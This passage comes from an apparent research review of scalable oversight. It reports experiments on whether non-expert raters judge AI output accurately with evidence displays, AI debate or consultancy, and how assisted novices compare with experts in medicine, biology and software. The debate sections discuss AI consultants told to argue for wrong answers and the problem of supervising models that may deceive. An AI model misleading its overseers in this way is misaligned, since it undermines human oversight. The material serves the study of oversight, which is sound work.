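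Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make raters more careful, as it had in the maze experiments. They offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who reached 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI had misjudged, but did not rise significantly overall. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on wrong verdicts as much as they did without the bonus. Raters who saw evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than unaided raters when both were offered the bonus, at 72.4% compared with 68.9%. This may be because unaided raters who try harder find much of the same evidence themselves.

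### What the best result owes to the assistant

To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence display with 264 people. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. When the majority vote was combined with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the doubtful sentences went to unaided raters. This is one of the few recorded cases in which people and an AI together clearly outperformed an AI that was better than the people.

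Voting helped this group a great deal, as we would expect if raters who saw quotations made fairly independent mistakes. Results from a later round weakly suggest that voting helps less when the display includes a verdict. With the best cut-off for each display, voting added 0.8 points to routed accuracy when raters saw evidence and 0.2 points when they saw everything the assistant produced. These differences are small, and the cut-offs were chosen using the same data.

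It isn't clear how much of the two-point gain over unaided routing came from the evidence. The repeat was open to people from all the earlier rounds, so many of its raters had done the task before, while the unaided votes behind the 89.3% came from the first round. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed, and their next experiment suggests it contributed a lot.

### When the raters improve

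That experiment used the same pool of raters, who had by then done a lot of fact-checking for this project and for other teams. Without help, individual raters now scored 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%.

Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. The display that most strongly suggested an answer, which combined evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still beat the AI alone, but it reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters shown evidence, so the assistance now added only 0.2 percentage points.

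On the doubtful sentences, practice added about seven points and the evidence about six, and raters who had both gained little more than raters who had only one. The most likely explanation is that practice and evidence help in much the same way. A beginner doesn't know what to search for or which page to believe, and a short list of good quotations makes up for that. A practised rater has learned to find such quotations. Assistance did replace a skill here, but one that ordinary online workers could learn on the job. Some of the improvement may also be due to selection, if weaker raters were less likely to come back.

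Skill at checking facts is also different from knowledge of a subject. Most people can understand a quotation that says nitrogen feeds algae, but judging a comment like the earlier one about warfarin takes a specialist. These experiments don't show how well the best display would work on such material.

The study also can't show how close the practised raters came to professionals, because it had no expert group. However, the researchers had three trained raters label each sentence to create the answer key. Scoring each of the three against the other two would give a rough idea of how well a trained person does, and how close 82.7% is to that level.

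The right display for a company's raters depends on who they are at the time. A display that helped new raters in a pilot could become useless or harmful once those same raters have worked on the project for a while. To notice the change, the company would have to keep comparing the assisted raters with an unaided group.

### Whether an AI's estimate makes people work less

The displays in these studies could also affect how hard people search for evidence themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this effect in a large, preregistered fact-checking experiment. Participants judged short statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy. After each statement, they saw whether they had been right.

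GPT-4o, without web access, gave only a probability that the statement was true, with no reasons or sources. The researchers had calibrated this probability and told participants at the start that they could take it at face value.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o (73.3%), but the two differed greatly at some levels of the estimate. When the estimate was 50%, people scored 62%, while GPT-4o could do no better than chance. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed it.

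In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design several ways of dividing the work and tested them on 2,000 new people.

| Who decides | People don't see the estimate | People see the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every statement | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o decides where it is confident, people decide the rest | 74.7% | 74.9% |

Seeing GPT-4o's estimates helped people when they had to judge every statement, although they still did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. A display with only three possible values worked just as well, at 72.5%. Letting GPT-4o decide the statements it was confident about helped more, and showing people its estimates for the remaining statements then made no significant difference.

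This result is understandable because, after routing, people receive the statements for which the AI's estimate is near 50%, and seeing such an estimate doesn't help them much. DeepMind's assistant also had low confidence on the sentences it passed on, but it could still show new raters quotations that contained the answer.

People put in less effort when they saw the estimate. They reported using an outside source for 63% of statements instead of 69%, clicked the Google link provided for 37% instead of 42%, and spent an average of 45 seconds instead of 48. The drop was largest where GPT-4o was confident. When its estimate was above 75%, reported use of outside sources fell by 11 points and time by seven seconds. When it was between 25% and 75%, they fell by only three points and one second.

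It can be sensible to spend less effort on statements that an AI is probably right about, and doing so did little damage here. The researchers estimated how often people would have been right using only what they had found or known themselves. Seeing the AI's estimate lowered that figure by 0.1 points overall, indistinguishable from zero, but by 2.7 points on statements that GPT-4o rated as false with high confidence. The calculation assumes that time, clicks and reported sources capture all the effort that matters, so it would not detect people keeping a page open for just as long but reading it less carefully.

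### Trusting the AI too much and too little

The bigger problem for these participants was that they gave GPT-4o's estimate too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that first-stage participants called certainly false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model of how people combined their own information with the AI's, correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting distrust of the AI by only 0.1.

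That finding is compatible with the over-reliance in the other two experiments, because people can reject correct advice and also accept wrong advice. DeepMind's raters who saw reasoning and verdicts rejected 14% of the AI's correct verdicts and accepted about 55% of its wrong ones. The form of the advice probably matters too. A bare probability gives people no argument to be persuaded by, whereas Si's participants said they had found ChatGPT's quotations convincing.

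Experts and non-experts may make different mistakes when using AI assistance. An earlier study by Agarwal and other co-authors found that professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight but were not overconfident in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If so, a display designed for non-experts could be wrong for experts. But reading X-rays differs from checking Wikipedia facts in many ways besides the expertise involved.

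GPT-4o is also well behind current models, so Agarwal and colleagues used 5,000 of the statements to calculate what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They assumed that people would respond to a given estimate as they had before. With web search, Sol alone matches the answer key on 86.4% of statements. The best division of work would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's estimates and judged every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

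The 86.4% figure probably understates Sol's accuracy. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the answer key, and in 12 of them the key was wrong or the answer was ambiguous. If that proportion holds for the other disagreements, Sol was wrong on about 5% of the statements, and anyone hired to find those mistakes would have to be more reliable than the people who wrote the key.

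## Experiments in which a non-expert hears both sides

In the fact-checking experiments, seeing a case for each answer protected people from the AI's mistakes but made them no more accurate than the sources alone did. People saw the two cases side by side, with no replies from either side, whereas in a full debate each side attacks the other's case.

### Why an opponent might stand in for expertise

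Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Suppose one copy of a model argues that a tenant owes a fee because clause 14 of the lease requires it, and a second copy argues the opposite. A rater with no legal training may not think to look for an exception. The second copy has the same legal knowledge as the first and is trained to win, so it will quote the exception if there is one. The rater then only has to read two clauses and decide which applies. In the strictest version of the proposal, the debaters narrow the dispute to a single small point, and the rater rules only on that.

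A judge also has some reason to believe a claim that a capable opponent leaves unchallenged. An ordinary critique doesn't give the judge this reason, because nobody had an incentive to attack it.

Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this condition as lying being harder than refuting a lie. This condition may not always hold. For example, a false claim about a drug can fit in one sentence while its refutation takes a page of pharmacology. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly warns that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are too complex to follow.

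### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In the first experiments, people wrote the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about the QuALITY stories, using quotations as support. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds with each story to choose an answer. These readers did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments. The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but this didn't help either.

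Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judges. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, could read it and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. For comparison, other sessions used consultancy, in which the judge questions one person who argues for a single answer. That answer was wrong about half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

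When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. So debate's advantage in this experiment depended on how well the lone consultant could deceive the judge.

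*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported a better result with AI debaters. The GPT-4 Turbo debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The researchers trained human judges and selected 21 from a group of 30. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, though on a separate, smaller set of questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

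Khan and colleagues also directly tested the assumption about lying, using AI judges. As debaters became more persuasive, the debater arguing for the true answer gained more than its opponent. Judges became more accurate as a result, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging evidence for debate, but the researchers note that developers had trained these models to be honest, and models that try to deceive might behave differently.

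### What a hidden story leaves out

A person who hasn't read a story lacks only the text, so once they see the right sentence, they understand it as well as anyone. But a rater without medical expertise may read a true sentence about warfarin and still not know how much it matters. Michael and colleagues say their experiment uses a limited notion of an expertise gap, and that it is unclear how the result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill.

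The verified quotations also contributed a lot to judges' accuracy. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. When the researchers removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate, because a debater could lie more freely. When they removed the arguments and kept the quotations, AI judges became much more accurate. Parrish's team saw a weaker version of this pattern in people, and it matches the DeepMind fact-checking result, where selected evidence helped and the AI's reasoning did not. Much of debate's value here may come from having two opponents choose the evidence. Outside a closed text, no software can certify that a quotation is both genuine and relevant, and Khan and colleagues point out that a strong model may have knowledge it cannot cite.

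Fiction is also convenient because judges start with no opinion. In 91% of Michael's debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. Raters who judge medical or political answers often already have an opinion.

### Judges who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they disagree strongly. The researchers screened 650 people and recruited 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. GPT-4o either argued both sides or acted as a consultant, citing sources that the researchers supplied. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each method.

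| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

General beliefs made little difference to the starting scores. Someone can be right that masks work and still misjudge a particular claim about masks. Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven points.

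Consultancy hurt the mainstream judges, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of their debates. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept it 40% of the time and sceptical judges 61%. The sceptical judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

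### Unfamiliar science, argued by a recent model

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports the experiment closest to the situation of a non-expert rater. It collected 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technical subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and the printing of human organs. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Its only advantage over the judges was its own knowledge, because it had no hidden text to draw on, and the judges had no verified quotations to rely on.

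Each participant first stated a general belief, such as whether they thought anyone had built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, and then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and dropped the idea as unworkable. After a three-round debate with at most 100 words per turn, participants chose again.

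The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, so that they could see debate both correct mistakes and cause them. The recruits were already fairly evenly split, and where they were not, a program randomly removed people from the larger side. This balance lowers the starting score, because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will naturally doubt that anyone banned them.

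| Method and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 29 (62%) | 33 (70%) |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 9 (20%) | 20 (44%) |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 29 (60%) | 28 (58%) |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 12 (38%) | 11 (34%) |

Overall, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate judges' starting accuracy was below chance, which left more room to improve, and most of the improvement came from judges with false beliefs. If 80% of the judges had started with the true belief and each belief group had responded as it did here, accuracy with debate would have risen from 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

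In consultancy, where judges heard only one side, their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but their accuracy did not improve. In debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

### How strong is the human result?

The debate group had only 92 people, and the result depends on the 23 who changed their answers. Nineteen went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. More people started out wrong, so some imbalance was likely even if switching had nothing to do with the truth. In that case, about 14 of the 23 would have switched to the right answer, fewer than the 19 who did. Carro and colleagues give a p-value of 0.028, after correcting for the number of tests they ran. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if debate had no effect.

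The comparison with consultancy is weaker. The consultancy group had 80 people, was less evenly balanced and started ten points higher. The two final scores, 53 out of 92 and 39 out of 80, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. Also, no group answered twice without reading anything in between, so the study cannot show how many people would have changed their minds just because they were asked again.

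Two other groups, totaling 232 people, also read a debate before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other, but neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 answers (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) were right afterwards. This gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than the headline figure of 16, and with this many people it is unlikely to be due to chance.

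Carro and colleagues may have made the judges' task easier by requiring the debater with the false statement to argue consistently from the false general belief. In the supersonic debate, that debater insisted that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist, while its opponent described Concorde's passenger service. Anyone who remembers Concorde could settle that dispute. An assistant that makes a subtle mistake about aviation law would not have to defend such an obvious falsehood, so a non-expert might find the mistake harder to catch.

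### Several judges for each debate

Carro and colleagues also sorted judges into 72 groups of three, with each group having read the same debate, and counted their votes. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, again with a corrected p-value of 0.028. With simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, a final score only two groups lower.

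Voting alone would produce roughly this pattern. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will be right 65% of the time by majority vote, and voting lowers scores that start below 50%. The researchers formed these groups after collecting the data, mostly from people whose answers appear in the results above, so the voting figures do not independently confirm that debate works. With 72 groups, the true figure for weighted voting could be anywhere from about 54% to 76%.

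People who discussed a debate in small groups after reading it became more confident but not more accurate (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). A company that wants several opinions on an item would do better to collect them separately, which is also cheaper.

In Khan's experiment, pooling answers from up to six judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The researchers could not tell whether pooling corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters', because judges of the same question could see different debates. Either way, the large gain suggests that judges who hear both sides don't all make the same mistakes, which would be an advantage over raters who all see the same verdict.

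### AI judges do not benefit consistently

If debate worked equally well with a weaker AI model as the judge, developers could do without the human. Carro and colleagues tested eight models on the same subjects, and the results were mixed:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
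| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, mostly favoured whichever side spoke first. It was right 68% of the time when the true side spoke first and 27% when the false side did. When the researchers imitated the human groups by instructing models to hold a true or false belief, debate significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o but not the other large models.

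The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate. This fits Carro and colleagues' summary of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which found that debate helps an AI judge only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters have that advantage over people who know little about mirror molecules or fusion reactors.

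However, the first column shows that a rater who copied GPT-4o's answer without reading a debate would have scored 86%, compared with 59% for people who read a debate and 65% for the best voting method. The gap was smaller in Khan's experiment, where an AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5% and the human judges of debates scored 88%. By the standard of the deference baseline, neither experiment gives a developer a reason to add a human judge while the model's own answers are honest, but supporters of debate are mainly interested in cases where nobody can assume that they are.

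### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Beating a consultant may be only weak evidence that debate would beat an ordinary helpful model, because the consultant by design argues for the wrong answer about half the time, while a real assistant is usually right. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case and accept that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time.

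Rahman's data allow a rough estimate of how much this matters, because they separate the sessions by whether the consultant was right. Judges were right in about 84% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. If a consultant is right on a share *a* of claims, and judges respond as they did here, their accuracy will be

$$h = 0.84\,a + 0.37\,(1-a)$$

This reaches debate's 70% when *a* is about 0.7. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, judges would score 79%, well above debate but below the 90% they would get by accepting everything the consultant told them. The estimate probably understates the consultant's advantage over debate, because judges who knew the consultant was usually right would trust it more.

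Open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it thinks is correct, is a fairer comparison for debate. *Confirmation bias* used a version of this, and hearing both sides showed no overall advantage. Another alternative gives the judge two one-sided cases, each written without seeing the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried this with an AI judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and it was the strongest of their alternatives to debate. Some of debate's advantage over a single consultant may therefore come from hearing a case for each answer, even without rebuttals.

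Testing judges with a consultant that is wrong half the time is useful because it shows how raters do when the assistant is wrong. In Rahman's experiment, judges were right in only 37% of the sessions where the consultant was wrong. In a debate, the judge doesn't learn which side the model favours, so the judge can't copy its verdict. If debate kept judges near 70% accuracy even on the claims a model gets wrong, it would remove most of the shared error that a reward model could learn.

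But none of these experiments tested that. The researchers told the consultant to argue for a wrong answer, and in a debate on the same question the opposing debater usually had access to the truth. When a model is honestly mistaken, both debaters share the mistake, and the one defending the true answer may not know the facts that would prove it. Si's fact-checking experiment did include honest mistakes, and on those claims people who read arguments for both answers were right well under 70% of the time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, so there is no further evidence from practice yet.

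### No experts among the judges

None of these debate experiments had domain experts judge the same items without help. Khan and colleagues, whose judges scored 88%, took a comparison figure of 89% from earlier readers who had the full text. That figure is probably too low, because they kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, and they expect people with the text to score above 89% on those. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% from the debaters' opinions of the answer key. Both figures describe people who had read a story rather than people trained in a subject.

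Rahman's answer key came from experts who had checked the claims against journal articles, but no such experts served as judges. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from specialist sources and did not have specialists verify them. In one pair from that study, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor, produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the false one is that it never generated any plasma. A fusion physicist would know the answer before the debate began, so specialists would probably score far above 59% on questions from their own field.

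## Studies that compare assisted novices directly with experts

Medicine offers the most direct tests of whether AI assistance can replace expertise, because researchers can show specialists and generalists the same image and let some of them use an AI tool. Tests of language models have rarely included both AI assistance and raters with different levels of expertise. GPQA's non-experts could search the web but had no AI assistant, and CriticGPT's contractors were all experienced programmers. However, generalist doctors know far more medicine than most raters do, so the medical results probably overstate how well assisted non-experts would perform.

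### Generalists and dermatologists

The main results of *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) cover 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians, generalists who refer difficult cases to specialists. Each doctor looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. If the AI suggested a different diagnosis, the doctor could ignore it, add it to the list or put it at the top. The doctor then saw the correct answer.

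Each doctor worked with one of two AI systems. The ordinary one was right for 47% of images. The researchers made the other to imitate a future system by correcting 65% of the ordinary system's mistakes, which raised accuracy to 84%. They told the doctors only that the AI was not perfectly accurate.

On the eight diseases that made up most of the images, unassisted dermatologists put the right diagnosis first 27% of the time and unassisted generalists 13%. Scores were low because the doctors had a single photograph, no patient history and no list of diagnoses to choose from. The ordinary AI raised the generalists to 22%, five points below unassisted dermatologists, and the improved AI raised them to about 31%, four points above. The ordinary AI also raised dermatologists to 36%, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 14 points.

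The AI helped generalists more with listing the right disease than with ranking it first. If an accepted suggestion replaced the third diagnosis, the generalists' lists contained the right disease 46% of the time, up from 17% and compared with 37% for unassisted dermatologists. Generalists had often accepted the right disease as a possibility without ranking it first. The task was diagnosis, but ranking is the part of it closest to rating, because a rater has to decide both whether a criticism could be true and whether it settles the comparison between two answers.

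Some of the generalists' shortfall came from the screen layout. Groh and colleagues randomly varied the order of the three buttons. Assisted generalists were seven points less accurate when the button for putting the AI's suggestion first was at the bottom. That difference was larger than the five-point gap between assisted generalists and unassisted dermatologists.

The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's suggestions, but many were wrong anyway. On images where the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of both groups fell by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of these cases. The generalists had few correct diagnoses to lose, so this low rate is not strong evidence that they resisted the AI's mistakes. When the suggestion and all of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong, generalists ranked the wrong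 suggestion first 14% of the time and dermatologists 10%. The doctors also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and they got feedback after every image. Both conditions probably made them more careful, and most raters work without them.

One result suggests that the same AI suggestion helps people more if they know the subject. The ordinary AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but the gap in generalists' accuracy between the two widened by about five points when they used it. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that the AI prompts doctors to consider diseases, and that generalists know less about which of those diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

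### Chest X-rays

Reading X-rays resembles rating more than naming a disease does, because the doctor examines a finished image and reports what is wrong with it. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that draws boxes around suspicious areas, much as a critique points to a flaw. The study came from the tool's developer, Imagen Technologies. Six radiologists and 18 other doctors judged 238 cases with and without the tool.

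The researchers measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. Specialists in internal medicine improved from 0.800 to 0.895 with the tool, surpassing unassisted radiologists, who scored 0.865. The 18 non-radiologists also included emergency and family doctors, who scored lower without the tool. The published averages imply that the 18 as a group scored about 0.74 without the tool and 0.865 with it, the same as the unassisted radiologists.

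This is among the clearest evidence that assisted non-specialists can match unassisted specialists on a task similar to judging. Radiologists improved less, to 0.900, and the two groups no longer differed significantly when both used the tool, although a test with six radiologists could easily miss a modest difference. The answer key is a weakness because radiologists labelled the images that trained the tool, and a panel of radiologists decided the correct test answers by majority opinion. If most radiologists misread some kind of image, a doctor who accepted the same mistake from the tool would be marked correct.

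It also matters which experts the researchers choose for comparison. *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method* divides chest X-ray readers by experience as well as specialty:

| Readers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced non-radiologists | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| More experienced non-radiologists | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| Less experienced radiologists | 68.8% | 77.3% |
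| More experienced radiologists | 80.7% | 88.6% |

Less experienced non-radiologists using AI scored higher than less experienced radiologists without it, but lower than experienced radiologists. A company could therefore describe the same readers as better or worse than a specialist, depending on which radiologists it compared them with. Experience made more difference than specialty here. The tool raised every group's score by about eight points, so the gaps between groups stayed almost the same.

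Less experienced readers don't necessarily accept most of what a tool flags. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, the AI flagged 730 findings and a senior radiologist reported 600. Two junior radiologists reported 406 and 452 findings alone, and 449 and 502 with the AI. The juniors added only a small number of the AI's findings to their own, though these counts don't show how many findings were correct.

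### Stroke treatment

In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), Yan, Zhang and colleagues had 12 doctors assess patients with a suspected stroke. The doctors chose between dissolving a clot with drugs, removing it, giving standard medical treatment, or concluding that the patient had not had a stroke caused by a blockage. With four options, the task resembles choosing the best of several answers. For some decisions, the doctors received a language model's recommendation and reasoning. The hospital's multidisciplinary team supplied the standard for judging the decisions.

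Junior doctors from outside the specialty agreed with the team 60.0% of the time without the model and 84.6% with it. Junior stroke specialists working without it agreed 66.7% of the time. At first sight, the model more than made up for the other doctors' lack of specialist training.

The specialists in that comparison were a weak benchmark, however. About 70% of the patients had standard medical treatment, so a doctor who recommended it every time would have beaten unassisted juniors from both groups. The sample was also small. According to the article, only one doctor judged each of the 161 cases. Each doctor therefore judged about 13 cases, split between assisted and unassisted work, so the results for junior doctors probably rest on a few dozen decisions at most. The study is good evidence that the model improved inexperienced doctors' decisions, but weak evidence that it made them as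 good as an experienced stroke specialist.

### Biology questions with expert scores

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave biology benchmarks to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use only the web, while others could also use several leading language models from mid-2025. Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts, who could use anything except language models and help from colleagues.

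Assisted novices scored higher than experts on three of the four benchmarks. On one of these, assisted novices scored 41%, experts 31%, and novices with only the web 10%. On another, the scores were 28%, 22% and 5%, in the same order. On the benchmark where experts scored higher, they got 33% and assisted novices got 25%.

These gains are too large to dismiss, but all of the written and multiple-choice results come from the same ten people, who worked on the questions over two months. They also answered questions rather than judging other people's answers. A rater could use a language model's correct answer to mark a conflicting answer wrong, but participants were poor at telling when the model was right. Most of those with models tried to verify the models' output, yet when they reported being 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average.

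The effect of AI assistance may be different again for practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory in which access to language models did not raise novices' completion rates.

### Checking, writing and specifying software

The evidence from software covers three kinds of work, and checking code is the most like rating. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers about vibe coding, the practice of describing software to an AI and judging the result mainly by running it. All three groups held similar views of the code, agreeing that it was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look right and still behave wrongly.

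About 45% of professionals said they always checked AI-written code before using it, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never did. When the code failed, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another version instead of looking for the bug, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Warning non-developers that AI makes mistakes would only repeat what they already believe and wouldn't help them find the mistakes.

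Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, the three labels no longer predicted these habits. People who spent more hours coding without AI checked AI-written code more often. Practice may therefore matter more than job title, although the survey can't show which causes which. It also relied on people's own reports of what they did and didn't measure how many errors they caught.

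Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, looked at what happens when experts receive the work. They analysed 22,953 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from 1,719 people who used AI coding agents. They ranked contributors by how often they had submitted code over the life of their accounts, and compared the bottom half with the top half. Pull requests from the less experienced half:

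- attracted 4.5 times as many review comments
- had a 31% lower acceptance rate
- took about five times as long to resolve
- changed about 1.5 times as many files.

Both halves had AI, so the tools evidently did not make their contributions equally acceptable to maintainers. The researchers also read the 15 most heavily discussed feature requests from the less experienced half and found code that was plausible in itself but did not fit the project, for example because it did not follow existing privacy rules. But larger changes attract more comments, and maintainers may scrutinise strangers more than regular contributors. Many people in the less experienced half may also be skilled programmers who do most of their work elsewhere.

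This task involved producing work rather than judging it, so it provides little evidence about whether assisted novices can judge code. It does show that checking novices' work can take up experts' time, which an accuracy score would not measure. If a company has assisted non-experts write critiques or marking criteria for specialists to approve, the review may use up much of the specialist time the company hoped to save.

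Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that breaks a vague request for software, such as a recipe-sharing site, into a tree of small questions. Users choose or rank options, or reply that they don't know or don't care. The system updates the remaining questions after each group of answers and finally writes a requirements document, which describes what the software should do. The researchers scored each document by the share of intended requirements it satisfied.

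With GPT-5, structured questions raised the score to 67%, from 50% with ordinary conversation. The researchers' headline relative gain of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the score rose from 36% to 55%. The relative gain is about 19% when compared with Google's coding tool, which scored 46% without asking any questions.

Zhou and colleagues describe the results as expert-level, but no experts wrote documents for comparison. One language model wrote the target documents from information about real websites, another played the non-expert, and a third did most of the scoring. The researchers also hired one real non-expert to work through ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions. This is encouraging, but it can't establish expert-level performance. The task also differs from rating because people are the best authority on what they want from a website, whereas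 a rater who answers "don't know" to a question about drug doses leaves it unresolved.

### Right answers that users did not pass on

Simulated users can make an assistant look more helpful than it is. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) replaced their human participants with language models. The simulated participants scored better than the real ones, and their scores were only weakly related to those of real people.

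The real participants were 1,298 British adults. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might be responsible, and chose a course of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine. Three doctors agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The study used these answers as its standard, but had no group of doctors do the task under the same conditions as the participants.

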